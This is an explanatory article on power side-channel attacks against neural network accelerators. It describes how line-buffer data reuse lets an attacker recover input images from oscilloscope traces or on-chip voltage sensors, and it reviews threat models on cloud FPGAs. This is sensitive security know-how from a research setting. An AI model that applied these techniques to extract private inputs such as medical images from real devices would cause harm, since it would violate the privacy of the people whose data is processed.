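# Side-channel leakage from data reuse in neural network accelerators

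## Neural network accelerators and power side channels

In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) recovered pictures of handwritten digits from the electrical power that a chip drew while it classified them. They did not read the chip's memory or know the weights of the neural network it ran. The chip was acting as a neural network accelerator, a circuit designed to run neural networks quickly and with little energy. It saved energy partly through data reuse, fetching each pixel once, holding it in a set of registers called a line buffer, and using it in several calculations. When neighbouring pixels are equal, little changes inside such a circuit from one moment to the next, so it draws less power. A record of the power therefore contains a rough outline of the picture.

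The digits came from MNIST, a public collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images commonly used to train and test image classifiers. MNIST has remained the usual target. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) compares input-recovery attacks, and all the earlier power attacks in its comparison used images of this size. Accelerators also process inputs that, unlike handwritten digits, need to be kept secret. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes an attack on a commercial accelerator, the Google Coral Edge TPU, through its electromagnetic emissions, and cites biometric features and medical images as data that such devices often process.

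### Convolution and the first layer

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a series of layers, and the first few of these perform convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, and the total becomes one value of the output. For a 3 × 3 kernel w and an image I,

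O(x, y) = Σ w(a, b) · I(x + a, y + b),

where a and b each run over 0, 1 and 2. Take a strip of image three pixels high and four wide, on the left below, and the kernel on the right:

```
0   0   0   200          -1   0   1
0   0   0   200          -1   0   1
0   0   0   200          -1   0   1
```

The kernel fits over the strip in two places. Over the first three columns, every pixel is 0, so the total is 0. One step to the right, the window (the patch of pixels under the kernel) includes the bright column, and the total is 3 × 200 = 600. This kernel responds to vertical edges. Training produces many kernels with different weights. The networks in the 2018 experiments had 64 in the first layer, each applied to the whole image. A complete layer also adds a constant to each total and applies a non-linear function. For a colour image, it first sums the results from the red, green and blue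 channels.

Wei and colleagues chose the first layer because its input is the image itself, so the power it draws depends directly on the pixels. Each total also involves only a few pixels, nine for a 3 × 3 kernel, which limits how many unknowns an attacker has to work out from one measurement. Later layers work on values that earlier layers have already transformed. The inputs to the first and later layers differ sharply in a binarised network, which restricts its weights to +1 and −1. Wei and colleagues attacked a network of this type. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (Moini, Tian and colleagues, 2020) describes another, in which the first layer receives whole numbers from 0 to 255 while every later convolution receives only +1s and −1s.

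### Accelerators and FPGAs

Convolution is the heaviest part of the computation in such a network, and an accelerator has dedicated hardware for it. The designs that Wei and colleagues describe have similar layouts, with a controller, a unit that moves data to and from the main processor, buffers for the weights, buffers for images and intermediate results, and the compute units. One of the compute units is the convolution unit, which uses multipliers and adders to apply a kernel to the pixels in the current window. If the weights are +1 and −1, additions and subtractions can replace the multiplications. In the design that Wei and colleagues attacked, the convolution unit produces one output value per clock cycle. This regularity helps an attacker because each cycle in a recording of the power corresponds to a known position in the image.

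A manufacturer can build an accelerator as a fixed chip or load it onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic users can reconfigure after it is made. Wei and colleagues used an FPGA. They expect their attack to also work on fixed chips that use a line buffer, though they did not measure one. They say it does not apply directly to graphics processors, which organise computation differently.

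### Power, switching and bits

Most digital chips use a technology called CMOS, and their power consumption has two components. Static power comes from current that leaks through the transistors even when nothing changes; it equals the leakage current times the supply voltage. Dynamic power comes from switching. Each time a wire or register goes from 0 to 1 or back, the circuit charges or discharges a small capacitance. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula for it:

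P = αCV²f

Here α is the activity factor, the share of the circuit that switches in a clock cycle; C is the capacitance charged by the switching; V is the supply voltage; and f is the clock frequency. C, V and f are practically constant when a chip runs at a steady voltage and clock rate, but the activity factor depends on the data. If one set of pixels causes half as much switching as another, the dynamic power in that cycle is also halved.

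Sanjaya and colleagues note that static (leakage) power has grown as transistors have shrunk and now rivals dynamic power in many uses. Wei and colleagues treat static power as very low, which is less true of newer chips. Static power still adds a fairly steady amount to the total, while dynamic power varies from cycle to cycle, and the attacks exploit this variation.

An attacker can rarely simulate every wire, so they estimate switching from the bits of the data, using two counts. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of 1 bits in it, and the Hamming distance between two values is the number of bit positions in which they differ. For example, the grey levels 127 and 128 are 01111111 and 10000000 in eight bits, so their Hamming weights are 7 and 1, and their Hamming distance is 8. A register that goes from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits, even though the two greys look the same. A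 register that already holds 127 and receives it again flips none.

Hamming distance is a more physical measure than Hamming weight because it counts bit changes. Hamming weight is the special case in which the earlier value was zero, and a useful approximation when the attacker does not know the earlier value. Etim and colleagues add that a pixel with more 1 bits causes more switching inside a multiplier. Finer models exist, such as one that assigns different power to 0-to-1 and 1-to-0 changes.

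None of these counts measures brightness. Etim and colleagues call a direct link between power and pixel value an optimistic assumption, which holds only to the extent that brighter pixels cause more switching in a particular circuit. MNIST comes close to meeting it because its images are nearly black and white, and black (0) has no 1 bits while white (255) has eight. The assumption fits ordinary photographs less well because they contain many mid-greys, such as 127, which has seven 1 bits, and 128, which has only one.

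### Side-channel attacks and encryption

A side-channel attack infers secret data from a physical by-product of computation, such as the time it takes or the power it draws, and doesn't require a flaw in the software. Power attacks became a major concern in cryptography after Paul Kocher and colleagues introduced differential power analysis, which statistically analyzes many power recordings to extract secret keys and can work even when the encryption algorithm itself is secure.

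A neural network gives an attacker more targets than a cipher, where the target is the key. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) sorts these targets into the network's architecture, its parameters and its inputs. The architecture and parameters belong to whoever trained the network, but the inputs often belong to someone else, such as a patient whose scan a hospital sends to an outside service.

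Such a service may well encrypt the scan, which protects it on the network and on disk, and a secure processor can also protect it in memory. But an ordinary convolution unit computes on the actual pixel values, so the chip has to decrypt the image first. The switching in its registers and adders then depends on the true pixels, so the attacker doesn't need the decryption key.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, and in principle it would close this gap. However, Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, judged its computational overhead too high for the systems of the time, and five years later Etim and colleagues still left it out of their study for the same reason.

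### Passive and profiling attackers

Wei and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. A passive attacker only measures the accelerator's power consumption while it processes the victim's input, and can recover an outline of that input. A profiling attacker has previously run chosen images through the accelerator and recorded the power consumed for each one. From these recordings, the attacker builds a power template, a table that links known patches of pixels to the power consumed in processing them. The attacker later looks up the victim's measurements in this table and can recover something closer to the actual pixel values.

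The 2018 paper calls the second kind "active", but "profiling attacker" is a clearer term because, in much of the literature, an active attacker tampers with the device, for example by disturbing its voltage or clock. Méndez Real and Salvador say that feeding a network arbitrary inputs is normal, authorised use and does not make an attack active.

Both attackers are insiders, either on the team that designed the accelerator or at the company that hosts it, and they can monitor power by attaching an oscilloscope or planting a hidden circuit. They know the image size and the structure of the network, which for the first layer means the kernel size and the number of input channels and kernels. They cannot read the inputs directly and do not know the weights. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, says the attack needs no knowledge of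 the network architecture, but the original threat model assumes the attackers have this knowledge.

Of these assumptions, knowledge of the network's structure seems modest, since many products reuse published architectures such as VGG and ResNet and keep only their trained weights confidential. The attacker also needs the image size to arrange a single long series of clock cycles into the rows of a picture. Access to the power supply is harder to obtain, at least in a data centre, but Mohammadi and colleagues point out that cameras, drones and other devices in the field are often within an attacker's physical reach. Moini and colleagues later removed the need for physical contact by placing a voltage sensor on the same FPGA as the victim's circuit, although commercial cloud services still give each FPGA to one customer at a time.

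### Scoring a recovered image

Studies of these attacks use several measures of success, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on another.

*Pixel-level accuracy* is the share of pixels that an attack correctly labels as foreground or background, and it applies to attacks that only separate the two. For MNIST, Wei and colleagues count every pixel with value 0 as background. Weak attacks can score high on this measure because most of an MNIST image is background. In the example digit that Moini and colleagues analyse, 125 of the 784 pixels belong to the foreground, so an all-black picture would score 84%.

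*Pixel-level distance* applies to an attack that estimates the grey values themselves. It is the average absolute difference between the recovered and true values of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, and lower is better. The 2018 paper introduces this quantity as a redefined pixel-level accuracy, which can be confusing because a higher accuracy would be better.

*Recognition accuracy* is the share of recovered images that a separate classifier labels correctly. Wei and colleagues used a classifier that correctly labels 99.2% of ordinary MNIST images. Guessing among the ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. Recognition accuracy comes closest to measuring whether the attacker has learned what the picture shows. It can be low even when the average pixel error is small, if the errors fall on the few strokes that distinguish one digit from another.

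*Normalised cross-correlation* compares the pattern of light and dark in two images A and B:

Σ(A − Ā)(B − B̄) / √( Σ(A − Ā)² · Σ(B − B̄)² )

The sums run over all pixels, and Ā and B̄ are the mean pixel values. Identical images score 1, unrelated ones score near 0, and an image and its photographic negative score −1. Because the formula subtracts the means and divides by the spread, a faded copy of an image gets the same score as the original. Moini and colleagues report the score as a percentage.

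*Structural similarity* does penalise fading. It compares two images window by window, and for each pair of windows it combines their mean brightness μ, their variance σ² and their covariance σ₁₂:

(2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ( (μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d) )

The small constants c and d keep the denominator away from zero. The mean over all windows lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 for identical images. Moini and colleagues used an 11-pixel sliding window, which covers a good part of a digit in a 28-pixel image.

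## Why a convolution engine draws less power when pixels do not change

Fetching a value from main memory uses far more energy than reading it from a register next to the multiplier that needs it. Designers can avoid many of these fetches in convolution because neighbouring windows overlap. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) describes a row of four processing units, each with its own small memory. In the first clock cycle, each unit reads a pixel. In the second, three of the units take their next pixel from a neighbour, so the chip reads one new pixel instead of four.

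This kind of reuse leaks information about the network. Weerasena and Mishra recovered the layer structure of networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16 from the pattern of memory transfers. That pattern depends on the sizes of the layers, not on the content of the picture. Information about the picture leaks through the registers and adders that handle the pixels on the chip.

### One pixel in, one result out

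Wei and colleagues and Moini and colleagues both attacked accelerators with a line buffer. For a 3 × 3 kernel and an image 28 pixels wide, Moini and colleagues describe it as three rows of 28 registers. Each register holds one 8-bit pixel, and the rows join end to end to form a single chain of 84. Every clock cycle goes as follows:

1. A new pixel enters at the left end of the first row, and every stored pixel moves one place to the right.
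2. The last pixel of each row moves to the start of the next row, and the last pixel of the third row drops out.
3. The last three registers of each row form the window. The convolution unit applies the kernel to these nine pixels and produces one output value.

The buffer's window covers a 3×3 block of the image because each row of registers is exactly as long as an image row, which is 28 pixels. If pixels are numbered in order of arrival, then when pixel t enters the buffer, the window holds pixels t−25 to t−27 from the first row of registers, t−53 to t−55 from the second and t−81 to t−83 from the third. Each group is offset by 28 pixels from the next, so the groups sit one above the other in the image. The only exception is at the end of an image row, where two out of every 28 window positions mix pixels from the right and left edges of the image. The accelerator has to discard those results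 or replace the stray pixels with padding.

A pixel away from the border appears in nine windows and is multiplied by a different weight in each. Without padding, a 28 × 28 image has 26 × 26 = 676 complete windows, which together use 6,084 pixel values. A circuit with no buffer would fetch all 6,084 from memory, but the line buffer fetches only 784. In the design that Wei and colleagues used, the whole image passes through the buffer once for each of the 64 kernels, so the buffer saves fetches only within each pass.

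### Two successive windows

Dynamic power comes from signals changing value. At the start of a cycle, each window register replaces its old pixel with a new one, and the wires in the multipliers and adders behind it then settle from their old values to their new ones. Because the kernel stays the same throughout the pass, the switching in a cycle depends on both the previous window and the current one.

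For a K × K kernel, suppose the previous window covered columns y to y + K − 1. The current window covers columns y + 1 to y + K of the same K rows. Together they cover K rows and K + 1 columns, so the number of pixels that affect the power of the cycle is

K × (K + 1)

The region contains 12 pixels for a 3 × 3 kernel and 30 for a 5 × 5 kernel. The strip in the earlier convolution example, three pixels high and four wide, is one such region.

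A window register does not change if it receives the value it already held. Since each register takes over the pixel of its horizontal neighbour, none of them change when every row of the strip is constant from left to right, even if the rows differ from one another. Wei and colleagues write that their method needs all the pixels inside the convolution unit to be identical, which is stricter than the switching requires. If switching alone determined power draw, the middle of a perfectly even horizontal stripe would draw as little power as a blank background. Handwritten digits are a poor test of this, because their strokes slant and have soft grey edges, so the same values seldom repeat exactly along a row.

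### Counting the bits

The number of window register bits that change in a cycle is the sum of the Hamming distances between horizontal neighbours in the strip:

D = Σ HD( p(r, c), p(r, c + 1) )

where p(r, c) is the pixel in row r and column c, HD is the Hamming distance, and r and c each run over 0, 1 and 2 for a 3 × 3 kernel. The table below applies this to six strips, each with three identical rows. The last column gives the total Hamming weight of the current window, for comparison.

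| Pixels in each row of the strip | Register bits that change | 1 bits in the current window |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (black) | 0 | 0 |
| 127, 127, 127, 127 (grey) | 0 | 63 |
| 255, 255, 255, 255 (white) | 0 | 72 |
| 0, 0, 0, 200 (edge) | 9 | 9 |
| 0, 0, 0, 255 (edge) | 24 | 24 |
| 127, 127, 127, 128 (invisible edge) | 24 | 45 |

The black, grey and white patches all leave the registers unchanged. An attacker who measured only this part of the power could tell that neighbouring pixels were equal, but not whether they were dark or bright. The number of bits that flip is also a poor guide to contrast, because the invisible edge in the last row flips as many bits as the step from black to white.

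A background has to be exactly uniform, or very nearly so, to draw noticeably less power. Wei and colleagues describe low power as a sign that pixels "share similar values", but similar values are often not enough. A step of one grey level flips about two bits, averaged over all the steps from 0 to 255. If every pixel in a grey background differed from its neighbour by one level, about 18 register bits would change per cycle, compared with 24 for a sharp black-and-white edge. The MNIST background is exactly uniform because all its pixels are 0.

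The exact power drawn by the adders behind the registers also depends on the weights. When the earlier kernel, with columns of −1, 0 and 1, slides from a black area into an area of grey level 200, the first grey column raises the total from 0 to 600, which flips four output bits. In the next cycle, a second grey column enters and the total stays at 600, so no output bits flip. In the third cycle, the total falls back to 0. Nine register bits change in each of these three cycles, and the partial sums inside the adders can change as well. But if no register in the window changes, no partial sum behind it can change either, whatever the weights are. A passive attacker can therefore find areas where pixels do not change without knowing the weights.

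The convolution unit carries out the same operations and delivers one result in every cycle, whether the image is a blank page or a detailed photograph. It draws less power on the blank page only because its registers and adders already hold the right values and do not switch. The circuit has no logic that checks whether pixels are equal, and a patch of 127s causes as little switching as a patch of 0s. Some other accelerators contain extra logic that detects zero or repeated values and skips the work. That logic is a separate source of leakage, which can also change how long a computation takes, and the first power attack gives no direct evidence about it.

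### Why recovered shapes look thicker

Each cycle depends on 12 pixels, so each pixel affects 12 cycles. With a 3 × 3 kernel, when a single white pixel on a black background enters the window, one register goes from 0 to 255 and eight bits change. In each of the next two cycles, the pixel moves one place to the right, so one register returns to 0, the next goes to 255, and 16 bits change. In the fourth cycle, the pixel leaves the window and eight bits change. This four-cycle sequence occurs three times, 28 cycles apart, as the pixel passes through each of the window's three rows.

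If an attacker marks a foreground pixel for every busy cycle, the single white pixel appears in the recovered image as a patch three pixels high and four wide. With a 5 × 5 kernel, the patch is five high and six wide. Wei and colleagues compare the effect to dilation, an image-processing operation that widens the shapes in a picture, and note that the recovered digits look "fatter" than the originals.

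A cycle in a black gap between two vertical strokes is quiet only if the previous and current windows both fit inside the gap. The gap must therefore be at least K + 1 pixels wide, which is four pixels for a 3 × 3 kernel and six for a 5 × 5 kernel. Narrower gaps produce no quiet cycles, so they are filled in when the attacker recovers the image. In an image only 28 pixels wide, this can close the loop of a digit, and it is the main reason larger kernels reduce the attacker's accuracy.

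The engine also draws less power inside large bright shapes, because the pixels there do not change. In each row, a tall white bar w pixels wide (w > K) produces K busy cycles at its left edge, then w − K quiet cycles, then K busy cycles at its right edge. An attacker who labelled every quiet cycle as background would recover a hollow bar. The effect is small for handwritten digits, which have thin strokes, but it would matter for pictures with large, flat, bright areas.

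### The convolution unit's share of the power

So far the count has included only the nine registers in the window, but all 84 registers in the line buffer shift in every cycle. The single white pixel flips 16 bits each time it moves to the next register, whether or not it is in the window. The total number of bit flips in the buffer therefore hardly varies while the pixel passes through. This total shows that a white pixel is somewhere in the last three rows, but not its exact position.

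Even in a more detailed picture, the sum of the differences between adjacent pixels in the buffer changes slowly. Each cycle adds the difference between the two newest pixels and removes the difference between the two oldest, leaving the rest unchanged. The multipliers and adders are the only components connected solely to the window, so they provide most of the information about position. How well an attacker can locate a pixel depends on the share of total power these components draw.

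Wei and colleagues estimated this share with XPower Analyzer, a program that simulates the power consumption of FPGA designs. They tried four versions of the line buffer:

| Image channels | Row length (pixels) | Kernel | Convolution unit (mW) | Total (mW) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 3 × 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 85% |
| 1 | 32 | 3 × 3 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 81% |
| 1 | 28 | 5 × 5 | 1.25 | 1.51 | 83% |
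| 3 | 28 | 3 × 3 | 1.78 | 2.07 | 86% |

The convolution unit accounts for more than 80% of the power in all four designs. It also draws more power when it processes more pixels at once. The first design processes 9 at once, the third 25, and the fourth, which has a separate line buffer for each colour channel, 27. Wei and colleagues therefore use total power as a rough estimate of the convolution unit's power, so the attacker does not have to measure the unit separately.

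These figures are approximate and come from simulation. Lengthening the rows from 28 to 32 pixels adds storage registers but no arithmetic, yet the estimate for the convolution unit rises by 12%. The figures also seem to cover only the line buffer and its convolution unit. In a complete accelerator, memories and control circuits add to the total, so the share would be lower. An attacker can tolerate a lower share more easily if the rest of the chip draws steady power than if its power varies from cycle to cycle.

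### Hamming distance and Hamming weight

The explanation above is based on Hamming distance, but Moini and colleagues attribute the leak to the size of the pixel values. Foreground pixels are close to 255, so they produce larger sums, which cause more switching in the adders. In Moini and colleagues' recording of one digit, the voltage generally dropped more in cycles when foreground pixels first entered the window than in other cycles, which fits this explanation. In their survey, Sanjaya and colleagues attribute the difference to switching activity but don't specify whether it comes from changes in the pixel values or from their size.

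Images of thin white strokes on black cannot show whether power follows Hamming distance or Hamming weight. When a white pixel enters a black window, the previous value is 0, so the two measures are equal. In the bit-count table, both are 9 in one black-edge row and 24 in the other. They differ most on a solid white patch, where the window contains 72 ones and none of them changes. A wire that stays at 1 uses no more dynamic power than a wire that stays at 0, so a line buffer with a fixed kernel should draw little dynamic power there. A recording of a large white square would test this directly, but neither team reports one.

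Etim and colleagues used a different circuit to record patterns with large uniform areas. Some of their 224 × 224 pixel test images were split into a black half and a white half, and they recovered these splits clearly. Uniform black and uniform white evidently drew different amounts of power in this circuit, because a signal that depended only on whether neighbouring pixels were equal would have made the two halves look alike, with a line between them.

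The circuit's design probably explains this. It reads the image from on-chip memory and computes each output value by adding nine products in an accumulator. The voltage sensor ran at twice the speed of the victim's clock and took about 42 samples per output value, which suggests that each output took up to about 21 clock cycles, compared with one in the line-buffer designs. If the circuit performs the nine multiplications one after another, the weight at the multiplier changes at every step, even when the pixel does not. A black pixel always gives a product of 0, so few bits change, but a white pixel gives a different product for each weight, so many bits change even in the middle of a uniform white area.

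Etim and colleagues use Hamming weight as their main model for this circuit. Their experiment does not test the model independently, because they increased the victim circuit's power consumption according to the Hamming weight of each pixel to make the signal easier to measure. They also subtract the image's mean from each pixel before the convolution. If this happens before the pixel reaches the multiplier, the multiplier works on a different bit pattern from the one whose Hamming weight they calculate.

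In the images that Etim and colleagues recovered, smooth grey gradients appeared as separate bands. The researchers attribute this to the sensor's limited precision, but a signal based on Hamming weight could also produce bands, because an 8-bit pixel has only nine possible Hamming weights.

In other devices, the choice between the two measures depends on what a wire or register held before the secret value arrived. Méndez Real and Salvador describe an attack by Batina and colleagues on microcontrollers, small processors in which data travels over a shared set of wires called a bus. The microcontroller sets all these wires to 0 before each instruction, so the number of wires that change when a new value arrives is exactly the Hamming weight of that value.

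Registers in an FPGA usually keep their old value until the new one replaces it, and attacks on them tend to use Hamming distance. In one case that Méndez Real and Salvador describe, Yoshida and colleagues recovered 19 of 20 secret weights by comparing a chip's electromagnetic emissions with the Hamming distance in an accumulator register. In another, Dubey and colleagues attacked a ten-stage adder tree that stored its intermediate sums in registers. They chose these registers because register switching affects an FPGA's power much more than the logic between them does. About 45,000 measurements were enough to identify a correct weight with 99.99% confidence.

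Both of these attacks used known inputs to find weights, whereas an attacker who wants the picture faces the reverse problem. To use Hamming distance, Dubey and colleagues had to know what each register held before and after every clock cycle. They wrote a simulator that followed the adder tree cycle by cycle, which required hardware details that manufacturers often keep private. In either case, an attacker who lacks those details may have to settle for Hamming weight.

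## Measuring the power of each clock cycle

The bit counts in the previous section apply to single clock cycles, one for each position of the window. An oscilloscope instead records a voltage many times per cycle, and each reading includes current caused by earlier cycles, because the wiring that feeds the chip stores charge and refills with a delay. Wei and colleagues therefore had to convert this signal into one power value per cycle before they could look for a picture.

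### What the oscilloscope records

The accelerator ran on a Spartan-6 LX75 FPGA on a SAKURA-G, a circuit board made for testing power side-channel attacks. A 1 Ω resistor in the supply line produces a voltage drop of one millivolt for every milliampere the chip draws. Because the supply voltage is nearly constant, the current is a good measure of the power. The oscilloscope took 2.5 billion samples per second, or about 175,000 during the computation, which lasted about 70 microseconds. If those 70 microseconds cover one pass of the 784 pixels through the line buffer, each clock cycle lasted roughly 90 nanoseconds and contained about 220 samples.

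The voltage drop across the resistor was only a few millivolts, about the same size as the noise, so Wei and colleagues measured it through the board's amplifier. The amplifier passes changes in the voltage but blocks its constant part. As a result, the output slowly decays towards zero when the input is steady, and it swings below zero when the chip goes idle.

The power distribution network, the tree of metal wires that carries current across the chip, causes a different distortion. The wires have resistance, and neighbouring wires act as small capacitors. When the chip draws current during a busy cycle, some of it comes from charge stored in the network. The supply replaces that charge a little later, so the resistor registers that part of the current late. Wei and colleagues did not know the network's layout, so they assumed that it behaves roughly like an RC filter, which consists of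 one resistor and one capacitor.

If the voltage jumps at the start of a busy cycle and then decays with a time constant of half a clock period, about 86% of the signal falls within that cycle, 12% in the next and 2% in the one after. A completely quiet cycle would then seem to draw 14% as much power as the busy cycle before it. With a time constant of a full clock period, the figure would be 37%. Because the accelerator scans the image row by row, every edge would leave a faint tail to its right, in addition to the thickening that the window causes.

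### From samples to one value per cycle

Some techniques reverse an RC filter directly, but small errors in the trace cause large errors in their output. Wei and colleagues judged their traces too noisy for this, so they used a series of approximate corrections instead.

They began with a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above 60 MHz. Most of the oscilloscope's random noise is above that limit, while the rise and fall of the voltage within a clock cycle is below it.

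Next they restored the constant component that the amplifier had blocked. A circuit simulation showed that the amplifier stage suppresses only frequencies below about 250 Hz, far below those of a computation that lasts 70 microseconds. The correction adds back a small, fading share of every earlier sample:

r(n) = x(n) + (T/τ) Σ x(i) e^(−(n − i)T/τ)

x(n) is the n-th measured sample, r(n) is the restored one, and the sum runs over all samples before n. T is the sampling interval, 0.4 nanoseconds, and τ is the circuit's time constant, 640 microseconds. A constant signal would sag by about 10% in 70 microseconds, so without this step, processing the bottom of the image would seem to take less power than processing the top. An exact inversion would sum the restored samples instead of the measured ones, but the difference is below 1% over such a short recording.

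Wei and colleagues then had to divide the trace into clock cycles. They picked out a typical-looking cycle by hand, slid it along the trace, and calculated the Pearson correlation at each point. The best matches gave the position of each cycle. Pearson correlation measures how closely two curves agree in shape, regardless of their height, so a quiet cycle can match as well as a busy one.

The last step deals with the smearing. In each cycle the voltage rises sharply and then falls gradually, like the voltage on a capacitor as it charges and discharges:

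Charging: V(t) = V_p (1 − e^(−t/RC))

Discharging: V(t) = V_p e^(−t/RC)

V_p is the voltage when charging ends and discharge begins, and RC is the resistance of the supply network times its capacitance, which sets how quickly the voltage changes. For each cycle, a program finds the values of V_p and RC that best fit the samples and extends the discharge curve past the end of the cycle. It adds this trailing part to the cycle's total and subtracts it from the samples that follow before fitting the next cycle. In the example above, the program would add the 12% and the 2% to the total for the busy cycle that caused them.

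Errors can carry forward in this procedure. If the program overestimates one cycle's tail, it assigns too much power to that cycle and too little to the next. Wei and colleagues report recovered images only from traces that had gone through all the steps, so it is hard to tell how much the curve fitting contributes. Extraction took only 5.7 seconds per trace, about as long as recording the trace.

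Moini and colleagues did not need curve fitting in their own bench test. They used a ChipWhisperer CW305, another board for side-channel research, with a converter that read the supply voltage once per clock cycle, at the rising edge. They averaged the readings from ten runs on the same image. The CW305 has no bypass capacitors, which on ordinary boards sit next to the chip and smooth its supply. Without them, fast voltage changes stay visible, but the supply voltage can also drift slowly during a run.

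### A voltage sensor built from logic

An attacker with a circuit on the same FPGA can measure the voltage without a resistor or an oscilloscope. Logic gates slow down when their supply voltage falls, so the time a signal takes to cross a circuit indicates the voltage. A time-to-digital converter (TDC) measures that time. The version that Moini and colleagues built works as follows:

1. A rising clock edge enters an adjustable delay and then a chain of 256 identical stages. The stages are carry elements, which an FPGA normally uses to pass carries from digit to digit in an addition.
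2. When the next clock edge arrives, a register at each stage stores a 1 if the signal has already passed and a 0 if it has not.
3. The number of 1s is the reading. A lower voltage slows the signal, so it passes fewer stages and the reading falls.

The stages are 5 to 25 picoseconds apart, depending on the FPGA. On the ChipWhisperer's chip they are close to 25 picoseconds apart, and the clock ran at 50 MHz, or 20 nanoseconds per cycle. If a voltage dip slows the whole path by 1%, the signal falls 200 picoseconds behind and passes eight fewer stages.

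The real voltage drops are smaller, staying within about 6 millivolts on a 1-volt supply in the bench test on the same board. If delay rises in proportion to the drop, even the largest of them would change the reading by only about five stages. A single reading is therefore coarse, so the attacker has to average many.

The chain covers about 6.4 of the 20 nanoseconds, and the adjustable delay takes up the rest. An attacker tunes this delay so that the signal normally stops near the middle of the chain. Meyers explains that this leaves room for the reading to move in both directions. Chips of the same model differ slightly in speed, and temperature changes the delay, so the attacker has to calibrate the sensor on each new chip and again after a large change in conditions.

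Ring oscillators, loops of gates that switch repeatedly at a rate set by the voltage, can also serve as sensors, but they need long measurement periods, so they miss changes that last a single cycle. Meyers also describes routing delay sensors, which time a signal through the FPGA's ordinary wiring instead of a carry chain and are harder to detect.

### Sensing a neighbour

Two circuits on one FPGA can share a power distribution network even when their logic, inputs and outputs are separate. When the victim's convolution unit draws more current, the voltage around it dips, and a sensor elsewhere on the chip slows down slightly. The attacker reads the sensor through their own connection to the FPGA.

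The signal is weaker when the TDC is farther from the accelerator. Moini and colleagues placed the TDC either next to the accelerator or on the opposite side of the chip, and compared the image of one digit recovered from each position with the original. The table gives the normalised cross-correlation after noise removal.

| FPGA board | Sensor next to the accelerator | Sensor across the chip |
|---|---|---|
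| ZCU104 (laboratory) | 0.791 | 0.655 |
| VCU118 (laboratory) | 0.738 | 0.697 |
| Amazon F1 (cloud) | 0.716 | 0.547 |

The VCU118 and Amazon's F1 machines contain the same model of FPGA. The cloud machine did almost as well as the laboratory board when the sensor was close by, but clearly worse when the sensor was across the chip. These figures come from a single picture, so they give little indication of how much results vary between inputs.

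The laboratory results in the table come from averaging 3,000 runs of the same image with the same kernel, though the digit became recognisable after about 200. Moini and colleagues assume that the victim submits one image many times, as a surveillance camera might when nothing moves. An attacker who observes each image only once could not average the measurements.

In the bench method, Wei and colleagues put the constant component back, whereas Moini and colleagues removed slow changes by subtracting the average of the previous ten cycles from each TDC reading. This suppresses drift in the supply but adds some smearing. For example, the first quiet cycle after four busy ones comes out at −40% of the busy level, and the processing then discards the minus sign. A level that stays constant for more than ten cycles disappears altogether. The subtraction therefore distorts thin pen strokes less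 than it would distort large bright areas.

Etim and colleagues made the measurement easier by slowing the victim's circuit to 25 MHz, which gave their sensor more readings per pixel. They took about a million readings for each image. Only the victim's and attacker's circuits were on the chip, and on a busier FPGA, other circuits would also change the voltage. The sensor used less than 7% of a small FPGA's logic, but Etim and colleagues caution that a small sensor may not be useful, because the signal it receives depends on its location and on how the chip distributes power.

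The attacker must also know when the victim's computation begins. Many experiments signal this through a wire from the victim's circuit to the sensor, which a real attacker would not have. In *A Practical Remote Power Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators in Cloud FPGAs*, Tian, Moini and colleagues used changes in voltage instead. On an Amazon F1 machine, their sensor began recording after it detected one large voltage dip as data arrived from the host computer and another as the accelerator started work. The resulting trace closely resembled one recorded with a wired trigger.

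That trace revealed the sizes of the matrices that the accelerator multiplied, which is much less information than a picture contains. The sensor took one reading every five clock cycles, too few to separate neighbouring pixels in a design that processes one pixel per cycle. A simple vector-addition circuit caused no dip that stood out from the noise, so the automatic trigger would have missed it. Tian and colleagues also found F1 machines harder to attack than laboratory boards because the F1 power supply is steadier.

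### Who could take these measurements

The bench method requires physical access to the hardware, either by an insider or by someone who has bought or stolen a device containing an accelerator. The measurement would probably be harder than in the laboratory, because an ordinary product has no measuring resistor or amplifier installed, and its bypass capacitors smooth out some of the signal.

The on-chip method needs no physical access, but it requires two parties' circuits to be on the same FPGA. Etim and colleagues report that Amazon does not let customers share an FPGA in either its older F1 service or its newer F2 service. The F1 experiments only imitated sharing, because the researchers controlled both the victim and the sensor. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, scheduled F1 to retire on 20 December 2025. AWS offers F2 only in whole FPGAs, and even the small size introduced in its *Announcing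 the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge* (2025) includes a complete one.

No other large provider appears to offer shared FPGAs either. Microsoft rents out Azure machines with one to four FPGAs, but it plans to retire them on 31 May 2027 and recommends replacements that use graphics processors. In *Proteus*, Gust, Anzai and colleagues (2026) list further services from Alibaba and VMAccel, and treat sharing a single FPGA as something done in research systems.

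For now, the standard software also prevents an attacker from simply renting space on the same FPGA as a victim. Amazon's F2, Alibaba's F3 and Azure's FPGA machines all use AMD's XRT runtime, which programs use to load and control circuits on the FPGA. *Funky* (2025), which describes a system for managing cloud FPGAs, reports that XRT provides only one slot for a customer's circuit, so the *Funky* prototype runs one application per FPGA at a time. Research platforms such as Coyote provide several slots, and a provider could adopt one to avoid the cost of leaving expensive chips partly idle.

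Even on a single-customer FPGA, the customer's own design could contain a hidden sensor. Developers often buy or download ready-made circuit blocks, and Moini and colleagues point out that an untrusted block could contain a TDC. Unlike a tenant with their own connection, the attacker would then need a way to get the readings out.

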